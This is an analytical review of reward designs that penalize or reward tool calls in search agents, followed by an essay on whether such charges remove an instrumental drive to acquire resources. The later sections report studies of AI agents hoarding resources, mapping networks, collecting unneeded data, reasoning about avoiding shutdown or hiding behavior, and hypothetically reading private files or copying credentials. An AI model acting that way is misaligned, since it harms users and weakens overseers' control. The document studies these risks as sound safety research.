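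HiPRAG's penalty is well aimed at the extremes. A search for something the model has no idea about almost never counts as over-search, so it is almost never penalized. The penalty is less well aimed at half-known facts. If one search gives the right answer 60% of the time, the reward favors answering from memory once memory is right 50% of the time. With a gated penalty of 0.1, that threshold was 54%, so on a one-step question HiPRAG encourages guessing slightly more than the blunt penalty it replaces.

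Wu and colleagues report that over-search fell from over 27% "in baselines from previous work" to 2.3%. The 27% comes from an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, which introduced a method called β-GRPO. *AutoSearch* (Sun, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes β-GRPO as setting a confidence threshold and rewarding search decisions that the model makes with high certainty. The idea is that uncertainty causes many needless and missed searches. In a comparison of 3-billion-parameter agents, Search-R1 made 2.45 searches per question, β-GRPO 2.15 and HiPRAG 1.75. Wu and colleagues object that confidence is an imperfect guide to whether a search is needed. Their objection is supported by the fact that other models stated high confidence in wrong answers.

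The earlier paper also detected over-search differently, by removing the search results partway through an attempt and telling the model to continue from memory. So the drop from 27% to 2.3% reflects changes in both training and measurement. Wu and colleagues' own baselines, trained in the same output format but without the bonus, are a fairer comparison. They over-searched on only 3.8–8.4% of search steps but under-searched on 33.9–57.6% of the steps without a search.

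| Agent and training | Over-search, % | Under-search, % | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B with GRPO, no bonus | 5.2 | 43.3 | 61.2 |
| 7B with GRPO, HiPRAG | 2.3 | 32.6 | 67.2 |
| 7B with PPO, no bonus | 7.6 | 33.9 | 53.3 |
| 7B with PPO, HiPRAG | 6.2 | 29.0 | 64.5 |
| 3B with PPO, no bonus | 6.1 | 47.5 | 59.3 |
| 3B with PPO, over-search verdicts only | 4.9 | 52.7 | 58.8 |
| 3B with PPO, under-search verdicts only | 6.6 | 16.9 | 63.3 |
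| 3B with PPO, HiPRAG | 4.9 | 38.1 | 64.1 |

(An answer counts as right here if it contains the reference answer, which is more lenient than exact match.)

Among agents trained with both kinds of verdict, the lowest under-search rate was 29.0%, so even that agent got more than a quarter of the steps it took from memory wrong. The 2.3% over-search rate came from a different agent. Under-search covers only steps without a search, so it doesn't give the share of wrong final answers.

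In HiPRAG's 3B results, basing the bonus only on over-search reduced over-search by 1.2 points but raised under-search by 5.2, even though a judge had examined each search individually. Basing it only on under-search had the opposite effect, and accuracy rose by four points. Most of HiPRAG's gain seems to come from penalizing false recall, which an ordinary tool-call penalty does not do.

Other researchers have had less success with HiPRAG. When Sun and colleagues reproduced it with a 3-billion-parameter base model, exact match averaged 13.1%, compared with 32.9% for Search-R1. HiPRAG's longer answers score worse on exact match, which explains some of the gap. Tang and colleagues graded answers with a judge model, and HiPRAG's 7B agent was the most accurate of the trained agents they compared. But it made 2.19 searches per question, searched on every question it could have answered from memory,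 and had a step-level over-search rate of 19.5% on a measure adapted from HiPRAG's own.

### Charging only for searches beyond need

SAAS, from Tang and colleagues, first sorts the questions. For each one, the current model makes four attempts with the search engine turned off and four with it on. The program then applies one of three rules:

- If at least two of the attempts without search are right, the question needs no search, and every search costs 0.05.
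- If none of those is right but an attempt with search available is, the question needs a search. Only searches beyond the fewest in any right attempt cost 0.05 each.
- Otherwise the case is unclear, and searches cost nothing.

The charges apply only to fully correct answers. The program normalizes advantages separately for attempts with and without the search engine. Training begins with the answer reward alone, and the charges start only once accuracy on a validation set stops improving.

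The comparison below is with GRPO trained on the answer reward alone, averaged over seven question sets.

| Model | Accuracy, no charge | Accuracy, SAAS | Searches, no charge | Searches, SAAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.5 | 45.8 | 2.26 | 1.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2 | 48.7 | 2.94 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.6 | 52.8 | 2.21 | 1.25 |

The SAAS agents saved between 120 and 161 searches for each right answer they lost. Lin and colleagues' agent saved 18 under a flat penalty of the same size, and 27 with AdaSearch, which trains the decision to search separately. The SAAS agents had more surplus searches to cut, which makes them look better in this comparison, but that probably doesn't explain a gap this wide. When Tang and colleagues tried a fixed penalty in their own setup, accuracy fell below that of outcome-only training and the run collapsed around step 250.

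The 7B agent matched the version trained without the penalty on TriviaQA, where most questions ask for one fact, but scored 4.0 points lower on HotpotQA and 3.3 lower on 2WikiMultihopQA, which require combining facts. It also still searched on 45.9% of the questions it could have answered unaided.

Delaying the penalties mattered more than any other part of the design. When they applied from the start, the 3B agent's accuracy fell from 45.8% to 40.9%, while searches fell only from 1.13 to 0.95.

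### The fewest searches that worked

Lan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *LightSearcher*, use a charge close to OTC's. The program remembers the fewest calls, $n$, that have ever produced a right answer to a question. An attempt with $m$ calls and a right answer earns a thrift score of

$$e^{-0.75 \max(0,\ m-n)}$$

and a wrong answer earns none. Accuracy and thrift each make up half the reward, so one extra call cuts a perfect score from 1 to 0.74.

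The new part is written advice, which a language model produces every five training steps by comparing good and bad attempts. The advice goes into the agent's training prompt along with an example of a successful attempt. Lan and colleagues tested the tool-call penalty with and without these additions on HotpotQA, where F1 measures word overlap between the agent's answer and the reference.

| Training | F1, no charge | F1, charge | Calls, no charge | Calls, charge |
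|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without guidelines or example | 51.3 | 49.3 | 2.16 | 1.03 |
| With both | 54.5 | 54.1 | 2.06 | 1.62 |

The same tool-call penalty lowered F1 by two points without the guidelines and by 0.4 points with them. But the guided agent also dropped far fewer calls, so the guidelines only halved the F1 loss per dropped call.

The agent also shows a sign of giving up on hard questions. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four sets tested, it averaged 1.26 calls when it was wrong and 1.34 when it was right. On the other three, it made more calls when it was wrong, as expected if it keeps searching.

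AutoSearch (Sun and colleagues) has the agent write a trial answer after each search and identifies the first correct one. If that takes $t$ searches, each of those searches earns a reward of about $0.4/t - 0.05$, and each later search loses 0.1. If no trial answer is correct, every search earns 0.025, so a failing agent has a small incentive to keep looking. Another term rewards any search that brings the trial answer closer to the reference answer.

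A 3B agent trained with this efficiency term made 1.36 searches per question and scored 44.3% exact match, compared with 3.28 searches and 43.3% without it. This is the strongest evidence here that surplus searches are pure waste, but it concerns when to stop searching, not whether to start. On the three sets of mostly single-fact questions, the agent trained with the term averaged 1.03 to 1.07 searches, so it must have searched on nearly all of them. Sun and colleagues put its over-search on Natural Questions at zero, but their measure evidently doesn't count a needless first search, since a 3B model of the same family answered 21.6% of that set from memory in Tang and colleagues' tests.

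### A bonus instead of a charge

*LexiHorizon* replaces the penalty with a bonus for each tool call, which it withholds if the answer is wrong. A fully right answer earns 0.9, and each call adds 0.0045, up to a maximum of 0.135 at 30 calls.

The argument for a bonus is that agents can fail long research tasks by giving up too early. Suppose each new phrasing of a query has an independent 10% chance of finding the right document. Ten tries find it 65% of the time, and thirty tries 96%. Under a gated charge of 0.05 per call, a right answer on the twentieth call scores zero, so the agent gains nothing by searching further. Rewarding right answers without a charge would in theory favor persistence even without a bonus, but an agent that usually stops after five queries produces few long attempts for training to reinforce. A small bonus shifts training toward the long attempts that succeed.

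The resulting 9-billion-parameter agent outscored its untrained version on three tests of long web searches, with scores rising from 51.1% to 59.8% on XBench, from 32.0% to 35.9% on WebWalkerQA and from 36.4% to 38.5% on BrowseComp-ZH. These gains cannot be attributed to the reward alone, because training also doubled the text the agent could hold, from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, and replaced all but the last five tool results with short markers. The share of attempts that ended in a valid answer rose from 67% to nearly 100% when the limit doubled.

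The bonus has the opposite problem to the charge. *LexiHorizon* also divides by the spread of the group's rewards, so when every answer in a group is fully right, the attempts with the most calls get the positive advantages, however small the bonus. A penalty of 0.05 for each repetition discourages the crudest padding, since one repeat cancels the bonus for 11 calls, but it doesn't discourage new but pointless queries.

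Agents don't always need a bonus on long tasks. CARE-PO's 9-billion-parameter agent, which was penalized for tool calls, made 39% fewer calls than the untrained model on GAIA's long tasks and succeeded about as often. Whether a bonus is warranted depends on how much the next call is likely to add, which varies with the search engine and the question as well as the length of the task.

### Testing the estimate

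Every one of these charges, though not LexiHorizon's bonus, depends on an estimate of what the model can do without the next call.

| Method | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|
| HDPO | Right attempts in the same group that made fewer calls |
| β-GRPO | The model's confidence in its decision to search |
| HiPRAG | The model's unaided answer to each query, and a judge's check of each unsearched step |
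| SAAS | Four attempts with search turned off |
| LightSearcher | The fewest calls that ever worked |
| AutoSearch | A trial answer after each search |

CARL's critic, which assigns credit to each call without any charge, makes the same kind of estimate.

Lucky guesses corrupt most of these estimates of how much search a question needs. Suppose an agent can answer a question from memory 30% of the time. If SAAS called search unnecessary after one right answer in four attempts, it would do so 76% of the time. Requiring two right answers cuts that to 35%, and requiring three cuts it to 8%. Tang and colleagues tested all four thresholds and found accuracy of 43.1% with one right answer, 45.8% with two, 43.7% with three and 43.0% with four. The gain from one to two fits the arithmetic, but the fall after that doesn't, because stricter thresholds should protect more of the searches the agent needs.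 Part of the pattern may therefore be chance. SAAS at least makes a new estimate each time a question comes up. LightSearcher keeps its minimum permanently, so, like OTC, it is vulnerable to a single lucky guess.

Labels also become outdated as the model changes. In Tang and colleagues' training, the share of questions the agent could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. When they set the labels before training and left them unchanged, accuracy fell by three points. It isn't clear that outdated labels caused the drop. They understate what the model has since learned, so they should have led to too few penalties and more searches, but the agent searched slightly less, 1.07 times per question against 1.13.

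Judges also make mistakes, but this seems to be the smallest of the problems. Wu and colleagues checked 200 transcripts by hand and found their judges right on 98.3% of over-search verdicts and 95.6% of under-search verdicts. With a 4-billion-parameter open model as judge, the under-search figure fell to 92.5%. The agent's under-search then rose from 38.1% to 42.4% and its accuracy fell by 0.7 points, while its over-search didn't change.

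Facts that have changed since training are harder to handle, because the error can't be detected from the training data. Wu and colleagues illustrate their format with a question about the chief executive of the company that makes the PlayStation's graphics chip. The agent searches and finds Lisa Su of AMD, who has held the post since 2014. A model that remembers this could answer correctly without searching, so HiPRAG would count the search as waste and train the agent to skip it. If AMD then changed its chief executive, an agent that skipped the search would give an outdated answer.

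With a live search engine, HiPRAG's over-search test would catch such a change during training, because the old answer would no longer match the new page. But HiPRAG, SAAS and AutoSearch all trained with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which is older than the models. The under-search judge wouldn't catch the change either, because it relies on its own general knowledge, which may be just as out of date.

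### What remains of the trade

A short calculation shows how far better aim can go. As before, $p_s$ and $p_m$ are the chances of a right answer with a search and from memory, and $\lambda$ is a subtracted charge. Suppose the agent overestimates its memory by $e$, so that it acts as if its chance were $p_m + e$. It skips the search when $p_m + e \ge p_s - \lambda$, which means that on any question it skips,

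$$p_s - p_m \le \lambda + e$$

The left side is the accuracy the agent gives up by not searching. If the charge is 0.05 and the agent estimates the accuracy of its memory perfectly, it loses at most five percentage points on each skipped question. If it overrates its memory by 20 points, it can lose 25.

Better-aimed rewards reduce both terms. They lower the penalty on needed searches and give the agent practice at telling which questions need one. But neither term reaches zero. An agent skips searches mostly when it estimates a high chance of answering correctly without one, and those estimates are disproportionately likely to be too high. The agent will therefore lose some accuracy even if its estimates are right on average.

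Even a perfect estimate of how often the agent can answer from memory would not remove the trade-off between fewer searches and accuracy. The rules for skipping a search in SAAS and AdaSearch depend only on how well the agent answers from memory. The agent can therefore skip a search on a question it gets right 50% of the time from memory and 90% of the time with a search, which lowers its accuracy on that question by 40 percentage points. Someone still has to decide how many extra searches are justified for each additional correct answer.

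The trade disappears where the model's memory is as reliable as searching, or where the answer is already in the image. It shrinks on facts the model only half knows, where SAAS loses between 0.7 and 1.5 points while cutting roughly half to two thirds of the searches. Those scores come from questions whose answers did not change. A developer could remove the penalty for questions about prices, officeholders and other things that change, but none of these rewards does so.

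## Whether a charge removes a drive to acquire or only prices it

An agent that searches half as often after training with a tool-call penalty may have lost a general tendency to acquire things, or it may have kept that tendency and learned that searching lowers its score. A test of trivia questions would not distinguish the two cases. The difference would matter more in an agent that could also obtain passwords, money or computing power.

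The worry about a drive to acquire rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that gathering resources serves most goals. This claim goes back to Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Omohundro uses "drive" for a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it, so the word doesn't imply an urge. By the same reasoning, he expects agents to use their resources efficiently. Bostrom adds that an agent may prefer less knowledge if acquiring it takes a lot of resources. On this account, an agent's thrift doesn't show that it has stopped valuing resources.

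Philosophers dispute how widely the argument for instrumental convergence applies. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) cites Dmitri Gallow's objection that agents with different goals may well pursue different means.

### Three explanations of heavy tool use

Heavy tool use could come from a general drive to acquire that carries over to other tools and settings, from a habit tied to the training tasks, or simply from the lack of a penalty on tool calls. Each explanation predicts different behavior when conditions change.

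| Change | General drive | Habit | Response to price |
|---|---|---|---|
| The charge goes away | Gathers more, even where this adds nothing | Behaves as before until retrained | Gathers more only where this helps |
| The agent gets a different tool | Overuses the new tool too | Repeats the old routine or loses it | Weighs the new tool's cost and benefit |
| Someone offers a resource the task doesn't need | Takes it | Ignores it | Takes it only if it might raise the score |

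Deleting the penalty after training can't show whether an agent makes fewer tool calls out of habit or in response to the penalty. The penalty is a term in the training reward, and an agent in use receives no reward, so deleting the term changes nothing and every agent would appear to be acting out of habit. A fair test has to either state the penalty in the prompt and then change it, or resume training without it and measure how quickly the extra calls return.

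### Thrift that stays after training

The argument that penalties shape an agent's dispositions also starts from the fact that nothing penalizes its calls in use, so any remaining restraint comes from the agent itself. The agent that Lin and colleagues trained with a penalty searched less even on question sets outside its training data. But these questions were similar to the training questions and used the same search engine, so a narrow habit would also explain the result.

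Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Any Budget*, come closer to changing the price. Their agent, AnySearch, reads in its prompt how many searches it may make. During training the limit varied between one and five. Part of the reward for a right answer depends on the share of the budget left over:

$$R_{\text{abs}} = c \cdot \frac{B - m}{B}$$

Here $B$ is the budget, $c$ is correctness and $m$ is the number of searches, as before. One search uses up a fifth of this term with a budget of five and would use up an eighth with a budget of eight. A larger budget therefore works like a smaller penalty per search.

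After training, Sun and colleagues raised the budget to between six and eight. On Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions, the 7-billion-parameter agent got about 40% right with a budget of five and 42% with eight. They infer that the agent had learned to adjust its searching to its budget, but the gain is only two or three questions.

AnySearch's published HotpotQA scores provide more evidence about a drive to gather. They imply that the agent averaged about 1.1 searches per question when allowed six, compared with 1.8 for Search-R1 under the same limit. Extra searches carried no penalty at that point, so an agent with a general drive to gather should have made more of them. The average is consistent with a habit of searching about once.

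### What a price leaves in place

An agent that responds to price keeps gathering wherever the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Suppose a resource raises the chance of success by $b$ on each of $N$ tasks, and acquiring it takes one call at price $\lambda$. If the agent's reward covers all of those tasks, the call is worth making when

$$N b > \lambda$$

A search result for one trivia question has $N = 1$, and if the agent already has the answer, $b$ is close to zero, so even a small charge makes the search not worth running. A login that raises success by one percentage point on each of 100 later tasks is worth 1 in total, or 20 times a charge of 0.05. A charge therefore removes the least useful acquisitions first and leaves the most useful ones, which are the ones Omohundro and Bostrom's argument is about.

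Search agents in these experiments train on one question at a time, so nothing they gather has any later value. Their training therefore can't reward stockpiling or teach them to avoid it. If an agent trained on long jobs with shared files or accounts, the return on a tool call would also include the later value of what it gathered.

A penalty also applies only to the actions it specifies, and guessing is just one of the unpenalized actions an agent may switch to. *ESearch-R1* (2025) trains an agent that looks for objects by moving around, asking questions or consulting its memory. Training with penalties led it to replace some heavily penalized moves with memory lookups, which carried no penalty. That substitution was sensible and happened to be harmless. But if only searches were penalized, an agent could equally switch to reading a user's private files, provided that carried no penalty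 and worked as well.

*ESearch-R1* also reports that its agent beat the baselines under several cost settings, and concludes that the agent learned a general policy for weighing information against cost. This result doesn't establish that, because an agent with one good fixed routine could also beat the baselines at each setting.

### More turns at every charge

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, varied the size of the charge during training. They trained FlyBy-4B, a small reasoning model that can put short questions to larger models. It chooses among three grades of help, from a 128-token reply by a cheap model to a 1,536-token reply by a much stronger and more expensive one. The helpers never see the original problem. The reward is

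$$R = c\,(1 - \lambda \hat{C})$$

where $\hat{C}$ runs from 0 for the cheapest attempt in the group to 1 for the most expensive. The cost includes the model's own reasoning as well as its queries.

In all three training runs, with $\lambda$ at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, the number of turns per attempt grew, even though the earlier fine-tuning examples contained only one query each and the prompt told the model that one call is normally enough. The charge instead changed which helpers the agent queried. At 0.05 the agent gradually moved toward the more expensive ones, while at 0.1 and 0.2 it kept a stronger preference for the cheapest.

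The prices suggest a simpler explanation for this than a drive that the charge redirected without weakening. By the paper's figures, a full-length reply costs about as much as 128 tokens of FlyBy-4B's own reasoning from the cheapest helper and about as much as 7,100 from the most expensive. An attempt could contain up to 16,384 tokens of the model's own text, so a cheap query that saved a paragraph or two of reasoning lowered the total cost.

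The queries were also useful. In a test on 50 problems, Lee and colleagues stopped the agent at points where it had chosen to ask for help. Letting it ask raised the chance of a right answer by 5.3 percentage points on average, while making it keep reasoning barely raised it. An agent that weighs the charge against the benefit should ask more often under those conditions. But Lee and colleagues ran no version without a charge, so the experiment can't show whether the charge slowed the growth in turns.

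The highest charge, 0.2, began to discourage successful attempts. Lee and colleagues subtract the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, without dividing by the spread, and training discourages attempts that fall below the average. Each group contains eight attempts, so if even one is wrong, the average can be no higher than 0.875. The most heavily charged correct attempt scores 0.95, 0.90 or 0.80 under the three charges, so in such a group only the 0.2 charge can put it below the average. Lee and colleagues observed this happening at 0.2 and almost never at the lower charges.

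They also tested FlyBy-4B with different helper models, without retraining it. The share of hard problems it solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 46.0% to 43.2% with one replacement and 44.0% with the other. Its skill at asking for help therefore carried over fairly well. The published comparison gives total costs but no query counts, so it provides little evidence of whether the agent's restraint carried over too.

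### Surplus calls that follow the reward

The chemistry agent in *One Policy Is Enough* made 18.33 calls per question, nearly six times as many as it needed. Its reward was based on recall, the share of the reference calls that it had made. Extra calls did not lower the reward and could include a reference call that was still missing. Replacing recall with F1, which also counts the share of the agent's calls that were correct, changed the incentive.

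If a question needs three calls, an agent that makes those three and 15 others has a recall of 1, but only a sixth of its calls are correct, so its F1 is 0.29. An agent that makes only the three needed calls has a recall of 1 and an F1 of 1. Under three versions of the F1 reward, agents averaged between 3.06 and 3.16 calls, and none used up its budget without answering.

These were separate runs from the same untrained model, so the added term prevented the excess rather than removing it from an agent that already had it. The paper's results for another model, Llama-3.1-8B, are better evidence that training can remove an existing excess. Before training, only 36.7% of that model's calls were correct, which implies about seven calls per question. Reinforcement learning with an F1 reward raised the share to 95.3% and reduced the average to about three calls.

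The agent rarely repeated tool calls when repeats didn't affect its reward, which is evidence against a drive to call tools for its own sake. One of the F1 rewards depended only on which tools the agent had used, so using the same tool again neither raised nor lowered it. Only 0.6% of calls in that run were repeats, compared with half under the recall reward, where a repeat with different inputs could still earn credit.

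Still, the recall result shows only that rewarding calls can cause extreme gathering in a model that had no such tendency before. It is weaker evidence about search agents, which get no reward for the calls themselves.

### Agents that don't respond to the price

Treating the charge as a price assumes that agents respond to its size. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, tested this by stating the penalties in the prompt and varying them. In one task, an agent had to read a data file without being told its format. It could test one feature of the format at a time, or write code based on a guess and see whether it ran. Each test or code run reduced the final reward by a stated factor.

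If a test multiplies the reward by 0.9, for example, a code run multiplies it by 0.95 in the setting with the lightest code penalty and by 0.66 in the setting with the heaviest. An agent that responded to the penalties would often run code first in the lightest setting and test first in the heaviest. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the average reward from 0.229 to 0.259 and cut tests from 2.67 to 2.13 per task. But the trained agent still ran a test before its first piece of code at every penalty level, just as the untrained model had, even though its training covered many levels.

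The agent had needed an estimate of what a test would add. Ding and colleagues trained a small model to predict each file's format from its name, and they included the predicted probabilities in the agent's prompt during training. The agent then changed the order of its work as the penalties changed, and its average reward rose to 0.268.

They found a similar routine in question answering. Retrieving once multiplied the reward for a right answer by a factor between 0.1 and 0.65. Accuracy was 57.8% with retrieval on every question and 22.6% with none, so retrieving on an average question raised the expected reward only if the factor was above about 0.39. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-8B retrieved on 97.7% of questions, including nearly all of those where the penalty was prohibitive. The prompt told the model that the tool was expensive, so the high rate wasn't a response to free tools.

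Agents can learn to respond to a stated price. Ding and colleagues cite work by Berant and colleagues on models that adjust how often they ask clarifying questions according to a cost set by the developer. Capable models don't always do so unaided, though. *CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on planning trips with tools whose prices they could see. On the hardest tasks with fixed prices, GPT-5 found the cheapest sequence of calls a little under 75% of the time. When prices changed partway through without notice, that fell to about 35%. The measure counts a plan that costs even slightly too much as a failure, and newer models may do better.

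An agent that formed a habit of searching sparingly when searches were expensive may keep doing so when they become cheap or when a wrong answer would do more harm. A developer may not be able to change the habit just by raising the budget in the prompt.

### Direct measurements of resource-seeking

Search counts are indirect evidence about acquisition. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, measured it more directly by putting seven models in charge of a Linux computer. Each model did ten maintenance tasks in a row, ten times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. A judge model looked for actions beyond what the task required, including hoarding resources, exploring the network and collecting unnecessary data.

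Resource acquisition averaged 0.87%. The judge flagged 51 tasks for power-seeking of any kind, and human reviewers upheld 40. Corrected rates for individual models ranged from zero to 5.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, but Azarm and colleagues attribute much of its behavior to confusion. It could see the names of later tasks and started on them before being assigned them.

In a control test, the prompt explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges and expand its role. The judge flagged every run, yet the average score for resource acquisition was only 7.4%. Compared with that, the 0.87% is low but not negligible. The reviewers checked only a sample of the tasks the judge had passed and assumed the rest were harmless too.

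An agent can get a low rate by giving up early. Grok 4 Fast had a corrected rate of zero, but it abandoned hard tasks after four or five turns and completed at most 43% of them. Across all models, the judge flagged 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. A tool-call penalty that shortened attempts might therefore lower the measured rate without changing how the agent would behave in a long attempt.

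Measurements of what models say suggest something similar, though less certainly. Alparslan and colleagues gave 76 prompts to successive versions of OLMo-3-7B, an open model trained with rewards for correct answers to checkable problems. A judge looked for reasoning in favor of goals such as avoiding shutdown or hiding unwanted behavior. It found such reasoning in 25.0% of responses before preference training and reinforcement learning, 46.1% at the peak early in reinforcement learning, and 11.8% at the end. In a larger version of the model, the rate fell from 35.5% before those two stages to 22.4% at the end.

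So a model rewarded for right answers doesn't necessarily end up talking more about such goals. The early peak is uncertain because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of responses there. None of the six categories covers resource acquisition; the closest is whether the model would run copies of itself. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a reward for solving a mathematics problem gives a model little reason to gather resources. A search agent's reward does give it a reason to gather information, so the result may not apply to search agents.

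*Utility Engineering* (2025) looked at which outcomes models prefer and scored each outcome for the power it would give the model. Models' preference for non-coercive power was moderately strong and didn't grow with model size. Larger models generally leaned strongly against coercive power, though some capable ones did not. Stated preferences are weaker evidence than actions, and none of these studies compares a model trained with a tool-call charge with one trained without it.

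### Whether looking something up is acquiring power

A skeptic can object that all the search experiments are irrelevant. Reading a Wikipedia passage takes nothing from anyone, gives the agent no lasting advantage, and doesn't make it harder to shut down. On this view, the third search in the "Curious" transcript was slightly wasteful, and learning to skip it made an agent more efficient without making it safer.

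The objection is mostly right about the search agents described here. They can only query a fixed collection of documents, and they keep nothing they find after the question ends. If extra queries in that setting are poor evidence of a dangerous drive, a drop in queries is equally poor evidence that training removed one.

This argument is less convincing for agents with wider access. The definition that Azarm and colleagues use includes gathering unnecessary information as a possible sign of power-seeking, and on a real computer the difference between looking and acquiring can be small. Reading a configuration file may reveal a password. Mapping a network is only a series of lookups, but it shows the agent what it could reach next. The importance of a lookup depends on whether the information is sensitive, whether the agent can keep it, and what the agent can do with it. A charge per call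 reflects none of these, so a query that returns a date incurs the same charge as one that returns a list of passwords.

A developer who wants to prevent dangerous acquisition would do better to restrict access or to penalize specific acts, such as copying credentials. A tool-call penalty might still help a little by reducing how much an agent happens to come across.

A direct test would compare two agents that differ only in whether they were trained with a search charge, on the same maintenance tasks, with unneeded storage, permissions or credentials within easy reach. If the agent trained with the charge also took these less often, that would be evidence of a broader change in disposition. If the agent trained without the charge took something it didn't need on 0.87% of tasks, detecting a fall to half that rate with 80% probability would require about 5,400 tasks per agent.
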